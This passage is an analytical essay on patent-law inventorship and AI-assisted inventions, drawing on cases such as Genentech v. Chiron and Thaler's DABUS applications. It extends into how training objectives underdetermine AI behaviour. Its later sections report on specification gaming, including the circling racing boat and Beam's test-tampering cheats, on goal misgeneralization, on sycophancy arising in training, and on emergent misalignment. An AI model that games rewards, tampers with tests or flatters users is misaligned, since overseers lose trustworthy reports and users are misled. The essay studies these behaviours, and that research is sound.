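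In all these cases the helper was trying to solve the employer's problem, but Hiram Berdan's workmen solved one they had created themselves. Berdan had invented a breech-piece, the part that closes the rear of the barrel in a gun that loads from the back. In his model the hinge pin sat low enough to leave room for the cartridge. The men who built the first gun placed the pin too high by mistake, found the hinge was in the way, and cut a curve in it. Berdan wasn't there, and nobody consulted him.

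The company that later held Berdan's patent had it reissued to cover the curved hinge and sued the gunmaker Remington. In *Berdan Fire-Arms Manuf'g Co. v. Remington* (1873), Judge Woodruff of the federal circuit court in northern New York doubted that cutting away an obstruction was an invention. But he dismissed the case because Berdan had not invented the curve, which his design "neither contained nor contemplated". Unlike Winslow's spool, which filled a gap in Goulding's plan, the curve made up for a departure from Berdan's. Berdan's workmen came up with it while building his gun, but that alone did not make it his idea.

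### What Dr. Hintz noticed

Sometimes the other person adds nothing to the idea and only finds out that it works. Under the rule of inurement, that person's work can count as the inventor's own, and Burroughs Wellcome benefited from the government scientists' AZT tests in this way. The Federal Circuit set out the conditions for inurement in *Genentech v. Chiron* (2000).

Genentech and Chiron, two biotechnology companies, both wanted to use baker's yeast to make a human growth factor, a protein that causes cells to grow. Each joined DNA for the protein to yeast DNA that makes the cell release the protein, so that the company could collect it without destroying the cells. But Genentech's DNA had an additional section, and its yeast produced the growth factor with nine extra amino acids attached (a fusion protein). Genentech tried but failed to get the growth factor without them.

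Chiron had filed first, so Genentech could win only by proving that it had reduced the invention to practice before Chiron's filing date. Since the fusion protein was new, Genentech also had to show that it was useful. In 1982 Dr. Hintz, a consultant for Genentech, had tested samples of the protein. He measured the radioactivity of a piece of membrane with radioactive growth factor bound to it, added the fusion protein, and measured again. The radioactivity had fallen, which meant that the fusion protein had displaced some of the growth factor from its receptors.

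A protein can occupy a receptor without triggering growth, and it then interferes with the real growth factor. Hintz nevertheless concluded that enough of the fusion protein would make an animal or a human grow, and he thought the result so clear that he never repeated the test. He did not tell the inventors his conclusion. Two of them knew the test was positive, but they took it to mean only that the samples contained something like growth factor.

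The trial judge first ruled against Genentech, then changed her mind, reasoning that Hintz was the company's agent and so his understanding counted as the inventors' own. The appeals court reversed her. It set at least three conditions for an inventor to benefit from someone else's recognition that an invention is useful. The inventor must have conceived the invention, expected the sample to work for the invention's intended purpose, and submitted the sample for testing for that purpose. Genentech failed the last condition because when its inventors asked Hintz to test for "activity", they meant the presence of a substance like growth factor, not its ability to make anything grow.

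The judges drew the conditions from two decisions by the patent office's board in which the inventors won. In one, D'Silva sent a compound to his company's laboratory to find out whether it killed insects, which he expected it to do. In the other, De Solms sent a compound to be tested for whether it inhibited a particular enzyme. Both inventors were credited with the results as of the day the laboratory obtained them, whether or not anybody had told them. So Hintz's silence would not have hurt Genentech's inventors if they had asked him whether the protein promoted growth and had expected it to.

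This makes the purpose of the request very important, perhaps too important. Hintz would have run the same test on the same sample and drawn the same conclusion whatever the inventors meant by "activity". The trial judge found that they intended to use the fusion protein as a drug, and the appeals court let that finding stand. But wanting the protein to promote growth was not enough when they had asked Hintz a different question. The best defence of the rule is that a tester who answers the inventor's question confirms an idea the inventor already has, while one who notices something else has made a discovery. It is less clear that Hintz's conclusion was such a discovery, given what the inventors ultimately wanted.

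### Two facts about one graft

In *Cooper v. Goldfarb* (2001), the Federal Circuit applied the conditions separately to two things that Peter Cooper had learned about a tube. Cooper managed a plant in Flagstaff, Arizona, where W.L. Gore made tubes of expanded PTFE, a porous plastic. Surgeons were trying them out as artificial blood vessels. The plastic consists of solid lumps joined by thin fibrils, and the invention was a tube that tissue can grow into, with fibrils about 5 to 100 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) long.

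Cooper sent tubes to David Goldfarb, a surgeon at the Arizona Heart Institute, between February and April 1973. He did not yet know that fibril length mattered, or how long the fibrils in those tubes were. Cooper had the idea by June 5. On June 13 one of Goldfarb's grafts succeeded in a dog, and in July Goldfarb measured its fibrils and found that their length was within the range. Cooper had made the tube and was the first to conceive the invention, but to win he also needed credit for what Goldfarb had found out.

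The court credited Cooper with Goldfarb's finding that the graft worked, even though Cooper had no control over Goldfarb, who was free to use other tubes and run the experiments as he liked. Cooper had described the tubes in a letter as the latest attempt at a workable small artery, so he expected them to work and had sent them for that purpose. It didn't matter that he had the idea only after posting the tubes, as long as he had it before Goldfarb tested the successful one.

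Cooper got no credit for Goldfarb's measurement of the fibrils. His letter did not mention fibril length, because he was then thinking about how porous the material was. Even after June 5 he did not ask Goldfarb to measure the fibrils or to use tubes with fibrils of a particular length. The court wrote that Cooper did not have to tell Goldfarb his idea, but he did have to convey some information or request about fibril length. Asking Goldfarb to measure the fibrils might have been enough, provided Cooper also expected them to fall within the range. The law firm Oblon slightly overstates the requirement when it reads the case to mean that, if the tester is not an employee, the inventor must convey the idea for whatever feature is later in dispute.

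Cooper also pointed to microscope measurements of the material made in 1984, which showed that the fibrils had been the right length all along. The court accepted them as proof of what the tube was, but not of what Cooper had known about it in 1973. Goldfarb could rely on the same measurements because he had other evidence that he had measured the fibrils at the time.

Cooper lost, which was expensive for Gore. Cardiovascular Business' *Bard wins $371M judgment from Gore over vascular graft patent* describes an infringement suit over the same invention that ended in a $371 million judgment against the company. The judgment came even though Gore had made the successful tube and its plant manager had been the first to see why it worked.

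### Making something without knowing it

Cooper came to understand what he had made, but other people have made a new substance by accident and never noticed until somebody else discovered it and applied for a patent. The USPTO quotes *Silvestri v. Grant* (1974) for the rule that "an accidental and unappreciated duplication" does not defeat the rights of the first person to recognise the invention, even if that person came later. In *Langer v. Kaufman* (1972), nobody recognised a new form of a catalyst when it was first produced, and the court refused to treat that production as conception. In *Invitrogen v. Clontech* (2005), the Federal Circuit explained that an accidental maker has to prove that they made the invention and also understood it to have the features that make it inventive.

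According to the USPTO, an inventor can recognise an invention without understanding exactly why it works or realising that it qualifies for a patent. Someone who makes a new alloy and notices that it doesn't rust has recognised a rustproof alloy, even without knowing the chemistry. But they have to notice the property that matters. In *Estee Lauder v. L'Oreal* (1997), a company had completed successful tests before the crucial date, but nobody realised they had succeeded until after it, so the company could not claim the earlier date.

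Lawyers call an attempt to backdate recognition *nunc pro tunc*, Latin for "now for then", and the courts have long refused to allow it. Otherwise, once a rival had shown that a material was valuable, anyone with an old sample could test it and claim to have invented it first. The refusal also follows from the definition of conception as something that happens in the mind, because a test in 1984 can reveal what a tube was made of in 1973 but not what its maker was thinking.

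This rule is stricter than the use of hindsight in the AZT case, but in that case a draft from the time recorded the inventors' idea, and later tests helped the judges assess it. A person who unknowingly makes something has not formed an idea that later tests could confirm. The rule also lends some support to the majority in the AZT case on the T-cell patent. If a property can be present in a tube without the maker having thought of it, a drug's inventors can likewise fail to think of one of its inevitable effects.

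### When a plant counts as an invention

Inventors usually conceive an invention before making it, but under *Dunn v. Ragin*, plant breeders conceive a new variety only once it has grown and someone has recognised it.

The USPTO, citing *In re Beineke* (2012), requires the inventor of a plant to have contributed to creating it, in addition to having appreciated what was unique about it and reproduced it asexually, for example from cuttings. Someone who notices an unusual tree in a wood and takes cuttings doesn't qualify, because they did not help create it. A breeder who produces an unusual tree but fails to notice doesn't qualify either. Under the plant cases, then, an inventor doesn't need a particular idea of the plant in advance but must recognize what is unique about it.

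AI training resembles plant breeding, especially if, as Jack Clark says, AI systems are more grown than made. A developer chooses the data and the objective, waits, and then finds out what training has produced. But plant patents rest on their own section of the statute, which Congress wrote for people who grow plants and want to sell copies. At most, these patents show that a person can come to have a result in mind by selecting it after it appears, not that the breeder had it in mind while planting.

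### Taking the questions in order

No court has combined these rulings into a single test, but together they suggest four questions to ask about any result that another person or a process produced for a goal-setter.

1. What did the goal-setter picture beforehand? A complete idea of the result counts as conception, whoever did the building, but a goal alone does not.
2. What did the goal-setter delegate, and for what purpose? Details that fill in an existing plan usually belong to the person with the plan. An essential part that the plan lacked makes the helper an inventor too, and a complete solution may belong to the helper alone. A test result counts for the goal-setter only if they expected it and had asked for a test of that very thing.
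3. What did anyone notice about the result? Someone has to have recognised the features that matter, though not the reasons for them. A positive test is not enough if the people who receive it don't understand what it means.
4. When did they notice? Recognition counts from that day. Later measurements can establish what the thing was, but not what anyone knew about it.

OpenAI's researchers pictured a racing boat that finished races, and they expected the search for a high score, which they delegated, to produce one. The boat's circling is more like the curve in Berdan's hinge, which arose while others were carrying out the work and was not part of the design, than like Winslow's spool, which was a detail of Goulding's plan. The likeness is imperfect, because Berdan's workmen had departed from their model, while the optimizer did exactly what the score rewarded.

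The third and fourth questions lead to a different answer for the period after training. Once the researchers had watched the boat and understood what it was doing, they had the circling in mind. If they had then released the agent unchanged, they could not have said they had never pictured the circling. But this knowledge would not have changed what they had in mind when they chose the score.

Inurement is harder to apply to AI training. The rule credits one person with what another has recognised, but gradient descent only adjusts weights and recognises nothing. The better counterpart to Hintz is a human tester. Suppose a developer hires one to check whether a model answers medical questions accurately, and the tester privately notices that it flatters users who are wrong. By analogy with *Genentech*, the developer has not recognised the flattery until the tester reports it and somebody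 understands the report.

In patent law, Genentech lost priority because its request was narrow. A developer facing blame could gain from a narrow request, because the less it asked its testers to look for, the less it could be said to know. Anyone who used the patent rule to assign blame would also have to ask whether the developer should have ordered a broader test.

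## What have patent offices and courts decided about people who set goals for AI?

Goulding's blacksmith and Genentech's consultant were people, so a court could ask what each had thought of. When an AI system supplies the solution, a court can ask only what the people who built or used it thought of. In 2018, Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, raised this problem by applying to patent offices around the world for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He said that his AI system, DABUS, had conceived both by itself.

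USPTO refused to accept the AI system DABUS as an inventor, and the Federal Circuit agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The patent statute defines an inventor as an "individual", and the court took that to mean a human being because Congress had not indicated otherwise. The court did not decide whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help, as USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) points out. USPTO accepts that an AI system may do things that would make a person an inventor if a person did them. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's patent case in 2023, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that it has since declined to hear his copyright case too.

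So Thaler's loss settled very little about the more common case, in which an applicant gives an AI system a problem, likes the answer, and claims to be the inventor.

### An objective function that earned a share of the credit

The USPTO first addressed applicants who set goals for AI in February 2024, when it applied the *Pannu* test for joint inventors to anyone who invents with AI, even someone working alone. Each claim in the patent needed a significant contribution from at least one person.

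Under this guidance, a person who only presents a problem to an AI system may not be an inventor, though wording a prompt to draw out a particular solution could count as a contribution. Recognising that the output is an invention does not necessarily make someone an inventor, especially if anyone skilled in the field could see its use. Owning or overseeing the system is not enough. People who design, build or train a system "in view of a specific problem to elicit a particular solution" could be inventors.

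McCrackin (2024) reproduces a prompt from one of the USPTO's hypothetical examples, in which two engineers at a toy company ask an AI system to "create an original design for a transaxle for a model car". (A transaxle combines a gearbox and an axle.) The prompt contains no idea about how the transaxle should work, so by the USPTO's standard it only presents a problem.

In the USPTO's example *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, a professor named Marisa wants a prostate cancer drug that binds to the mutated form of a certain protein. Her university has an AI system that predicts how strongly a compound will bind to a target. Of about 20,000 known compounds, six score well. But Marisa and her colleague Raghu know from experience that compounds like these tend to fail in trials because the body handles them badly or they are toxic.

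Marisa therefore picks five properties that a good drug needs, decides on the best range for each, and combines them into a "scalar objective function", a single score for how good a compound is. Raghu builds a system called Molecule Optimizer, which converts a compound's formula into a list of numbers, adjusts the list to raise the predicted score, and converts the result back into a formula. He trains it on approved cancer drugs and fine-tunes it after Marisa makes and tests some of its suggestions. They then give it the six compounds, and it produces an altered version of each. Marisa makes the six altered versions in her laboratory and finds that one is the most promising treatment.

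The university claims a patent on that compound's structure. No person had worked out the structure, but the USPTO concluded that Marisa and Raghu were the compound's inventors. They had built the optimizer to solve a specific problem, which made the optimizer an "essential building block" of the compound, and Marisa "completed conception" when she recognised that the compound could treat the cancer. Lauren, the data scientist who had trained the binding predictor, was not an inventor because she had trained it for general use, without Marisa's problem in mind.

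The USPTO's example of Marisa is one of the closest in patent law to AI training, since she writes an objective and an optimizer finds something that scores well on it. The result is hard to reconcile with *Fiers v. Revel*, where having a method for isolating the DNA did not amount to conceiving it. The USPTO avoided this difficulty by relying on the doctrine of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. So even on this generous view, writing the objective contributed to a conception of the compound that was completed only later, in Marisa's laboratory.

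USPTO also reasoned that the compound could not have been created without Marisa's and Raghu's work. That doesn't distinguish them from Lauren, because without her predictor they would not have had those six compounds to improve. The relevant difference between Marisa and Lauren is that Marisa was working on this particular problem. A company that trains a general-purpose model is in Lauren's position for most of what its customers get out of the model.

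If no person had contributed enough to a claim, the USPTO required the applicant to cancel or amend it. One aim was to avoid "locking up innovation created without human ingenuity".

### When the tool supplies the whole solution

In November 2025, USPTO withdrew all of this. It now says the *Pannu* test is only for deciding whether several people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, so one person working with AI has no potential joint inventor. USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and says they remain tools even if they "generate ideas". It asks only whether the person conceived the invention under the ordinary test.

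This may be stricter for people who use AI, though it sounds friendlier. Suppose Marisa had built the optimizer herself. In 2024 she needed to make a significant contribution, and writing the objective helped to provide one. Now she would need to have conceived the whole compound. She could argue that she did so when she tested it, since the USPTO has not abandoned the doctrine of simultaneous conception. But that doctrine classically applies to an inventor who guesses that a substance will be useful and then tries it, and here the guess came from the optimizer.

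With Raghu involved, the *Pannu* test still applies, and it requires only a significant contribution from each of them. But it would be odd if Marisa became an inventor just because a colleague had helped her. A court would probably require the two of them to have conceived the whole compound between them, which raises the same difficulty.

Under the 2025 guidance, USPTO no longer tells examiners what to do when nobody conceived an invention, and the transaxle prompt could produce such a case. Suppose an engineer types it in and receives a complete, working design. The engineer had only a general goal, and the AI system cannot be an inventor, so it seems that nobody conceived the transaxle. USPTO describes AI systems as tools used by "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", which assumes that such a person exists.

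The engineer might argue that she conceived the transaxle by reading the finished design, because she then had a definite idea of every part. In 2024, the USPTO cited *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010) for the rule that deriving another's invention and appreciating it does not amount to conception. But if the AI system is only a tool, she has not taken the design from another inventor, which weakens one of the best reasons for denying her credit. She would still have to explain how she formed an idea that she first saw in finished form, and that is difficult under the ordinary test.

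An examiner may never question whether the engineer is the inventor, because the USPTO presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors. If she names herself and doesn't mention the prompt, a challenge is more likely to come years later, from a competitor trying to invalidate the patent.

Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, describe a real applicant who disclosed his prompt. In November 2024, Henry Perritt asked ChatGPT to design an AI system that would look for products infringing a patent. He drafted the entire specification with AI's help and explained this to USPTO in a declaration. In March 2025, the examiner issued a final rejection because the invention was obvious and not the kind of thing that patents cover, but did not object to Perritt as the inventor. Shchetynin and colleagues suggest that USPTO may already have been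 reconsidering its policy, or that Perritt had contributed enough. Perritt believed he had done more than the user in one of USPTO's examples, who became an inventor by prompting further, experimenting and changing the design.

### The same machine in other countries

Thaler kept trying elsewhere, and courts that agreed about DABUS disagreed about him.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2024 that an inventor must be a human being. But a person qualifies by having "substantially influenced the overall success", according to the German government's summary for WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The law firm Finnegan explains that the person's contribution need not itself be inventive. The court excluded only contributions that were insignificant to the solution or made on another person's instructions. Thaler could name himself as inventor and add that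 he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

The German judges also doubted that an invention could lack a human contributor. Foley & Lardner's *German High Court Rules AI-Generated Inventions Can Receive Patent Protection* quotes their view that no existing system searches for technical solutions "without any human preparation or influence". That is surely true, but it makes the test very easy to pass if preparation is enough. Shchetynin and colleagues cite an article by Kim that similarly argues that the court reduced naming an inventor to a legal fiction in which any human will do.

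In June 2025 a Swiss court accepted Thaler as the inventor of the food container. According to the Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a press release on the judgment, a person qualifies by contributing substantially to the AI system's processing of data, recognising the outcome as a patentable invention, and applying for the patent. *AI cannot be an inventor* (Züst, Ling and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thaler met this standard because he had trained DABUS, given it data, received the output and judged it patentable. The court did not say how much less he could have done and still qualified.

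The Swiss rule resembles the American one for plant breeders, who need not have pictured a new variety beforehand. It is much easier to meet than the American test for other inventions. It also goes further than the USPTO did in 2024, because Marisa had built her system for a particular problem, while Thaler says he had not.

Ten weeks later, in the High Court of England and Wales' *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the deputy judge, Michael Tappin, held that Thaler's claim to be the inventor was "obviously defective". The UK Supreme Court had rejected DABUS as an inventor in December 2023, but remarked that the outcome "might well have been different" if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a tool. Two days after the Supreme Court's judgment, he filed a form in a related application naming himself as the inventor.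 In the attached papers, however, he still maintained that DABUS had conceived the inventions independently, after training only in general knowledge of the field, and had itself identified what was new about them.

The English and Swiss rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Tappin declined to decide how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated invention, and noted that the foreign rulings came from different statutes. He asked only whether Thaler's papers contradicted his form, and they did. The Swiss court looked at what Thaler had contributed and found that he had recognised the invention. In his English papers, Thaler credited DABUS with recognising it.

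The British patent office's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the office would not have objected if Thaler had named himself as the inventor from the start. According to *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), a post on the law blog The IPKat, other people are certainly naming themselves as inventors of things that AI created, and their applications don't get the scrutiny that Thaler's did. This is awkward because the patent system relies on applicants to tell the truth.

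The remaining cases are less informative. South Africa granted Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office does not examine claims about inventorship. An Australian judge also accepted DABUS as an inventor, but a higher court overturned the decision. Canada refused a patent for the food container in 2025 because it could not identify a valid inventor. Thaler has appealed, according to GreyB's *Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI as an Inventor on a Patent* (2025).

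### Could a patent do without an inventor?

In Switzerland, Thaler argued as a fallback that if DABUS could not be an inventor and no human had contributed, the application did not need to name anybody. This would be honest, because nobody would have to take credit for an idea they never had. It might also lead companies to disclose more inventions. Shchetynin and colleagues warn that companies unsure whether they can patent AI-assisted work may keep it secret, and allowing patents without an inventor would remove that doubt.

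The Swiss court rejected the argument because the statute requires every application to name an inventor. The German court also required one, even for inventions found with AI. This requirement is a good reason for a court to refuse, but it does not settle whether legislatures should change it.

A reader commenting on The IPKat's post argued that if a machine cannot be an inventor, somebody else must be, perhaps the person who created the machine, operated it or interpreted its output. This would fill the gap in the American guidance, but only by assuming that every invention has a human inventor, which the transaxle prompt gives us reason to doubt.

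The main argument against artificial inventors is about incentives. In its 2024 guidance, USPTO quoted a judge in Thaler's copyright case: "Non-human actors need no incentivization with the promise of exclusive rights". The prospect of a patent will not make DABUS work harder, and DABUS can't own or sell one. Applicants have a reason to name every person who deserves it, because someone left off a patent can go to court. Shchetynin and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot.

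These objections are strong against naming DABUS as an inventor but weaker against granting a patent with no inventor, because the people who pay to train and run AI systems do respond to incentives. The USPTO's better argument against patents with no inventor was that they could hold back later inventors.

### What 23 people made of six inventions

Because there were so few court rulings, Shchetynin and colleagues made up six AI-assisted inventions and asked 23 people whether the human researcher met the legal criteria to be named the inventor. The survey ran in August 2024, while the USPTO's first guidance was in force. Eleven respondents were experienced patent practitioners or professors, seven were students of intellectual property, and five had little or no knowledge of it. Only four of the 23 were experts in AI. Respondents had to assume that each invention was new, useful and not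 obvious.

| Invention | What the person supplied | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Folding bicycle | A request for patent claims to a bicycle that folds as compactly as possible | 4 | 3 | 16 |
| 2. Revised bicycle | Further prompts asking for a single frame with a folding fork and folding rear supports | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Air disinfection device | Five features of an existing device to vary in a simulation, with options for each | 15 | 5 | 3 |
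| 4. Device with one fan | The choice of a slightly less effective version that uses less energy | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| 5. Touchscreen gestures | An existing Apple patent claim, with a request to improve it without infringing it | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| 6. Revised gestures | Requests to make some terms of the new claim more flexible | 10 | 4 | 9 |

Most respondents rejected the person who had only asked for a compact bicycle as an inventor. One patent expert wrote that the prompt was too simple to be linked to any "inventive spark". The specialists disagreed more about the revised bicycle. One thought the user had provided the solution and the AI system had only written it up with obvious details. Another thought the extra prompts were unconnected to the innovative part of the claim, and a third thought the user had only selected among solutions.

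The air disinfection device won the most support. One patent expert compared the AI tool to laboratory technicians, who often carry out experiments that others have thought of. Another was undecided because the researcher had thought of a honeycomb-shaped filter without knowing whether it made sense, but under the AZT decision such doubt doesn't matter.

The gap in the device, which the claim sets at 4 millimetres, is a harder problem. The researcher had told the tool to try anything from 0 to 100 millimetres, and the tool found that 4 worked best. Under *Oka v. Youssefyeh*, having a class in mind may not count as having a particular member of it in mind, so the majority may have been more generous than US law. The survey did not tell respondents which country's law to apply.

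One expert in both patents and AI thought the researcher might have contributed to the conception of the revised touchscreen gestures by adding specific parameters. A patent expert replied, in effect, that the researcher had changed only how the invention was claimed.

Twenty-three people are too few to show what patent professionals in general believe, and support for the two touchscreen cases differed by only two respondents. Shchetynin and colleagues treat the survey as a pilot. They want companies, universities and others to file real applications with different proportions of human and AI work, and to appeal the rejections, until it becomes clear how much human work is enough.

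More rulings would help. The strictest version of the proposal ranks inventions by the percentage of human contribution, but conception doesn't depend on a percentage. Jeff VerHoef built the entire dog harness and still lacked the idea that mattered. Many commenters in the survey used a more precise test, which was whether the person had supplied the solution.

### An enzyme system with no known purpose

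In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running on its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Hunt (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that the discovery began with an unusual DNA pattern in the genetic code of viruses. In early October, nobody yet knew what the system does.

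Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Claude's reported discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

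Leaving aside whether patents can cover DNA found in nature, the first obstacle to patenting the system would be that nobody knows what it is for. The scientists in the erythropoietin case knew what their gene did but not what it consisted of, and the reverse is true here. Until someone identifies a purpose, nobody can show that the system achieves it, and nobody has conceived a use for the system. If a biologist later thinks of using it to edit genes, the biologist will have conceived that use, even if the enzymes could always do it.

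The next question would be what Anthropic's staff asked for. If they told the agents to look for anything unusual, they had a general goal, and under the US test they had not conceived the system before the agents reported it. If they described the kind of enzyme they expected and where to look, they were closer to Marisa, though the 2025 guidance would still require them to have had the complete idea. A Swiss court might well accept someone who set up the search, supplied the data and recognised the result as the inventor, since Thaler did little more than that. Someone whose choices substantially influenced what the agents found could also meet the German test.

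Mestre's complaint is therefore about how much Anthropic's staff guided the search, which a patent would also depend on. A company has a reason to play down that guidance when showing off its model and to emphasise it when applying for a patent. The best evidence would be the instructions that the staff gave the agents before and during those 21 hours.

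## How much of a trained system's behaviour does its objective settle?

The objective and the training data record what a developer asked for, much as the instructions to Anthropic's agents record what its staff asked for. Comparing that record with what the finished model does shows how much of the behaviour the developer specified.

A training objective almost always leaves some of a system's behaviour open. Training covers only some of the situations a model will meet, and a score measures only part of what the model does in them. Many different behaviours can therefore satisfy the same objective equally well, a problem known as underdetermination. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call much the same problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

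### Behaviours that tie for first place

Let a behaviour be a complete rule for what a system does in every situation it could meet. Each behaviour b has a loss L(b) on the training data, and L* is the lowest loss that any behaviour achieves. Developers rarely need the exact minimum, so allow a small margin ε. The behaviours that are good enough are then

S = all b for which L(b) ≤ L* + ε

The objective and the training data determine which behaviours belong to S, but they determine a single behaviour only in the unusual case where S has one member.

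An invented example shows how to count what remains open. A delivery robot can meet ten situations, such as a wet pavement or a locked gate, and can respond to each with one of four actions. A behaviour assigns one action to each situation, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible behaviours. That is 2^20, so singling out one behaviour takes 20 yes-or-no answers, or bits.

Suppose training covers seven of the ten situations, and one action scores best in each. A behaviour with a perfect score must take the best action in all seven, but it can take any of the four actions in each of the other three, so 4^3 = 64 behaviours tie. Picking one of the 64 takes another 6 bits, so the objective has settled 20 − 6 = 14 of the 20 bits.

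That calculation includes only behaviours with perfect scores. If each wrong action loses one point and the developer accepts a score one point below the maximum, S also includes behaviours with a single mistake. There are 21 ways to make one mistake (three wrong actions in each of seven situations), so S grows from 64 behaviours to 22 × 64 = 1,408, and the objective settles only about 9.5 bits.

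Counting bits also treats every situation as equally important. Fourteen of the twenty bits is most of the robot's behaviour by count, but if one of the three uncovered situations is a child running into its path, the two bits for that situation matter more than all the rest.

Training still produces only one of the 64 behaviours, so something other than the objective must determine which one. It may be the model's starting weights, the optimizer's tendencies, the order of the data or chance. Suppose the best action in six of the seven trained situations was to slow down. A learner that extends common patterns will probably slow down in the three untrained situations too. The developer never asked for that, but might have expected it if they knew how such learners work.

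*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models this process formally. A principal trains an agent to take particular actions in some situations. The agent takes those actions there, but in all other situations it acts on a bias that the training has shifted. The new bias is a compromise between staying close to the old bias and being consistent with itself. A principal who understands this should over-correct in the trained situations to shift the bias further. But if the bias could take any form, the principal would gain nothing by choosing training situations for their effect on the others. In the robot's case, a developer could then infer nothing about the remaining three actions from the seven correct ones. Developers can draw conclusions about untrained situations only if there is some limit to how the learner generalizes.

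### Three ways for a result to surprise a developer

In specification gaming, the objective favours the unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's boat scored higher by circling than it could by completing the course, so with a small enough margin, S excludes the behaviour its makers wanted.

Developers now expect specification gaming, even when they don't know what form it will take. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tested its Beam model's code in a separate environment during training so that the model could not tamper with the tests. The company also removed project history that might reveal the solution, and gave no reward when a second model judged that a submission was a cheat. When new cheats appeared during a run, it removed the tasks that allowed them. Reflection's staff clearly had cheating in mind, but they had not pictured the particular cheats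 they had to discover in the results. The patent rule in *Oka v. Youssefyeh* makes the same distinction between a class and a particular member of it.

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the objective is right. In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often missed it and ran to the end of the level.

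Unlike the boat's makers, these researchers had rewarded exactly what they wanted. Both behaviours were in S, and training happened to produce the wrong one. The researchers could reduce the problem by placing the coin randomly in some training levels, because an agent that always ran to the wall then lost points.

Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that a modest change in training was enough to make the agent pursue coins. They placed the coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level. Training did not require this, because no coin had appeared in the left four-fifths and an agent that ignored coins there would have scored just as well. The varied positions ruled out simply running to the wall, but the agent collected coins in the rest of the level because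 of how it generalized.

A follow-up paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), kept the coin at the right-hand end in training but used a different learning algorithm. Its agent continued learning in the test levels, without any reward information there, and learned to go for the coin. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because the agent also saw levels that the standard agent had not learned from. But both agents had the same reward information, so the objective cannot explain why one learned to collect coins and the other to run right.

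A developer may also find a trait that nobody rewarded. Such a trait can appear even in situations that training covered, because the training score doesn't measure it. Some of these traits are welcome. For example, Reflection used no search or browsing tasks in the first 83 percent of Beam's reinforcement learning, yet the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27 percent and 83 percent marks.

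### How an unrewarded trait spreads

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but training makes it more or less common anyway. Their analogy is the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

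The mathematics comes from evolutionary biology too. Each training step makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, and let ω be the output's new probability divided by its old one. If the trait is visible in the output itself, then

change in the average level of the trait = covariance of ω and s

The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and a training step multiplies the probability of every polite answer by 1.1 and of every rude one by 0.9. The share of polite answers rises from 50 to 55 percent. This can happen even if politeness is not part of the objective, as long as polite answers were more often correct. The full formula, the Price equation, has a second term for traits inside the model, whose measured level can change even when the output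 stays the same.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to adopt a user's wrong suggestion. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. In five conditions, each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D," which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. A further group of models received no hints. The researchers ran the training three times in each condition, then checked whether changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer to match.

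The hints had almost no effect on models that had trained without them, or with hints that were right 10 or 25 percent of the time. When the hints were right 50 percent of the time, one of the three runs produced a model that followed almost all of the user's wrong hints, and at 75 percent and at 90 percent, two of the three did. Runs in the same condition ended differently even though they had the same objective and equally reliable hints, and differed only in random draws, including which questions came up.

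It is less clear that the sycophancy went unrewarded. When hints are right 75 percent of the time, a model that always follows them earns the reward 75 percent of the time, which is more than its own answers would earn while it is still bad at arithmetic. But this is well below the best score, since the models trained without hints learned to answer 99 percent of the test questions correctly. Training can evidently end outside S, which makes the objective an even poorer guide to the result than counting ties suggests.

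### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also affect behaviour that has a much less obvious connection to the task than hint-following has to arithmetic. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The fine-tuned model then gave hostile or harmful answers to a selection of open-ended questions unrelated to code about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

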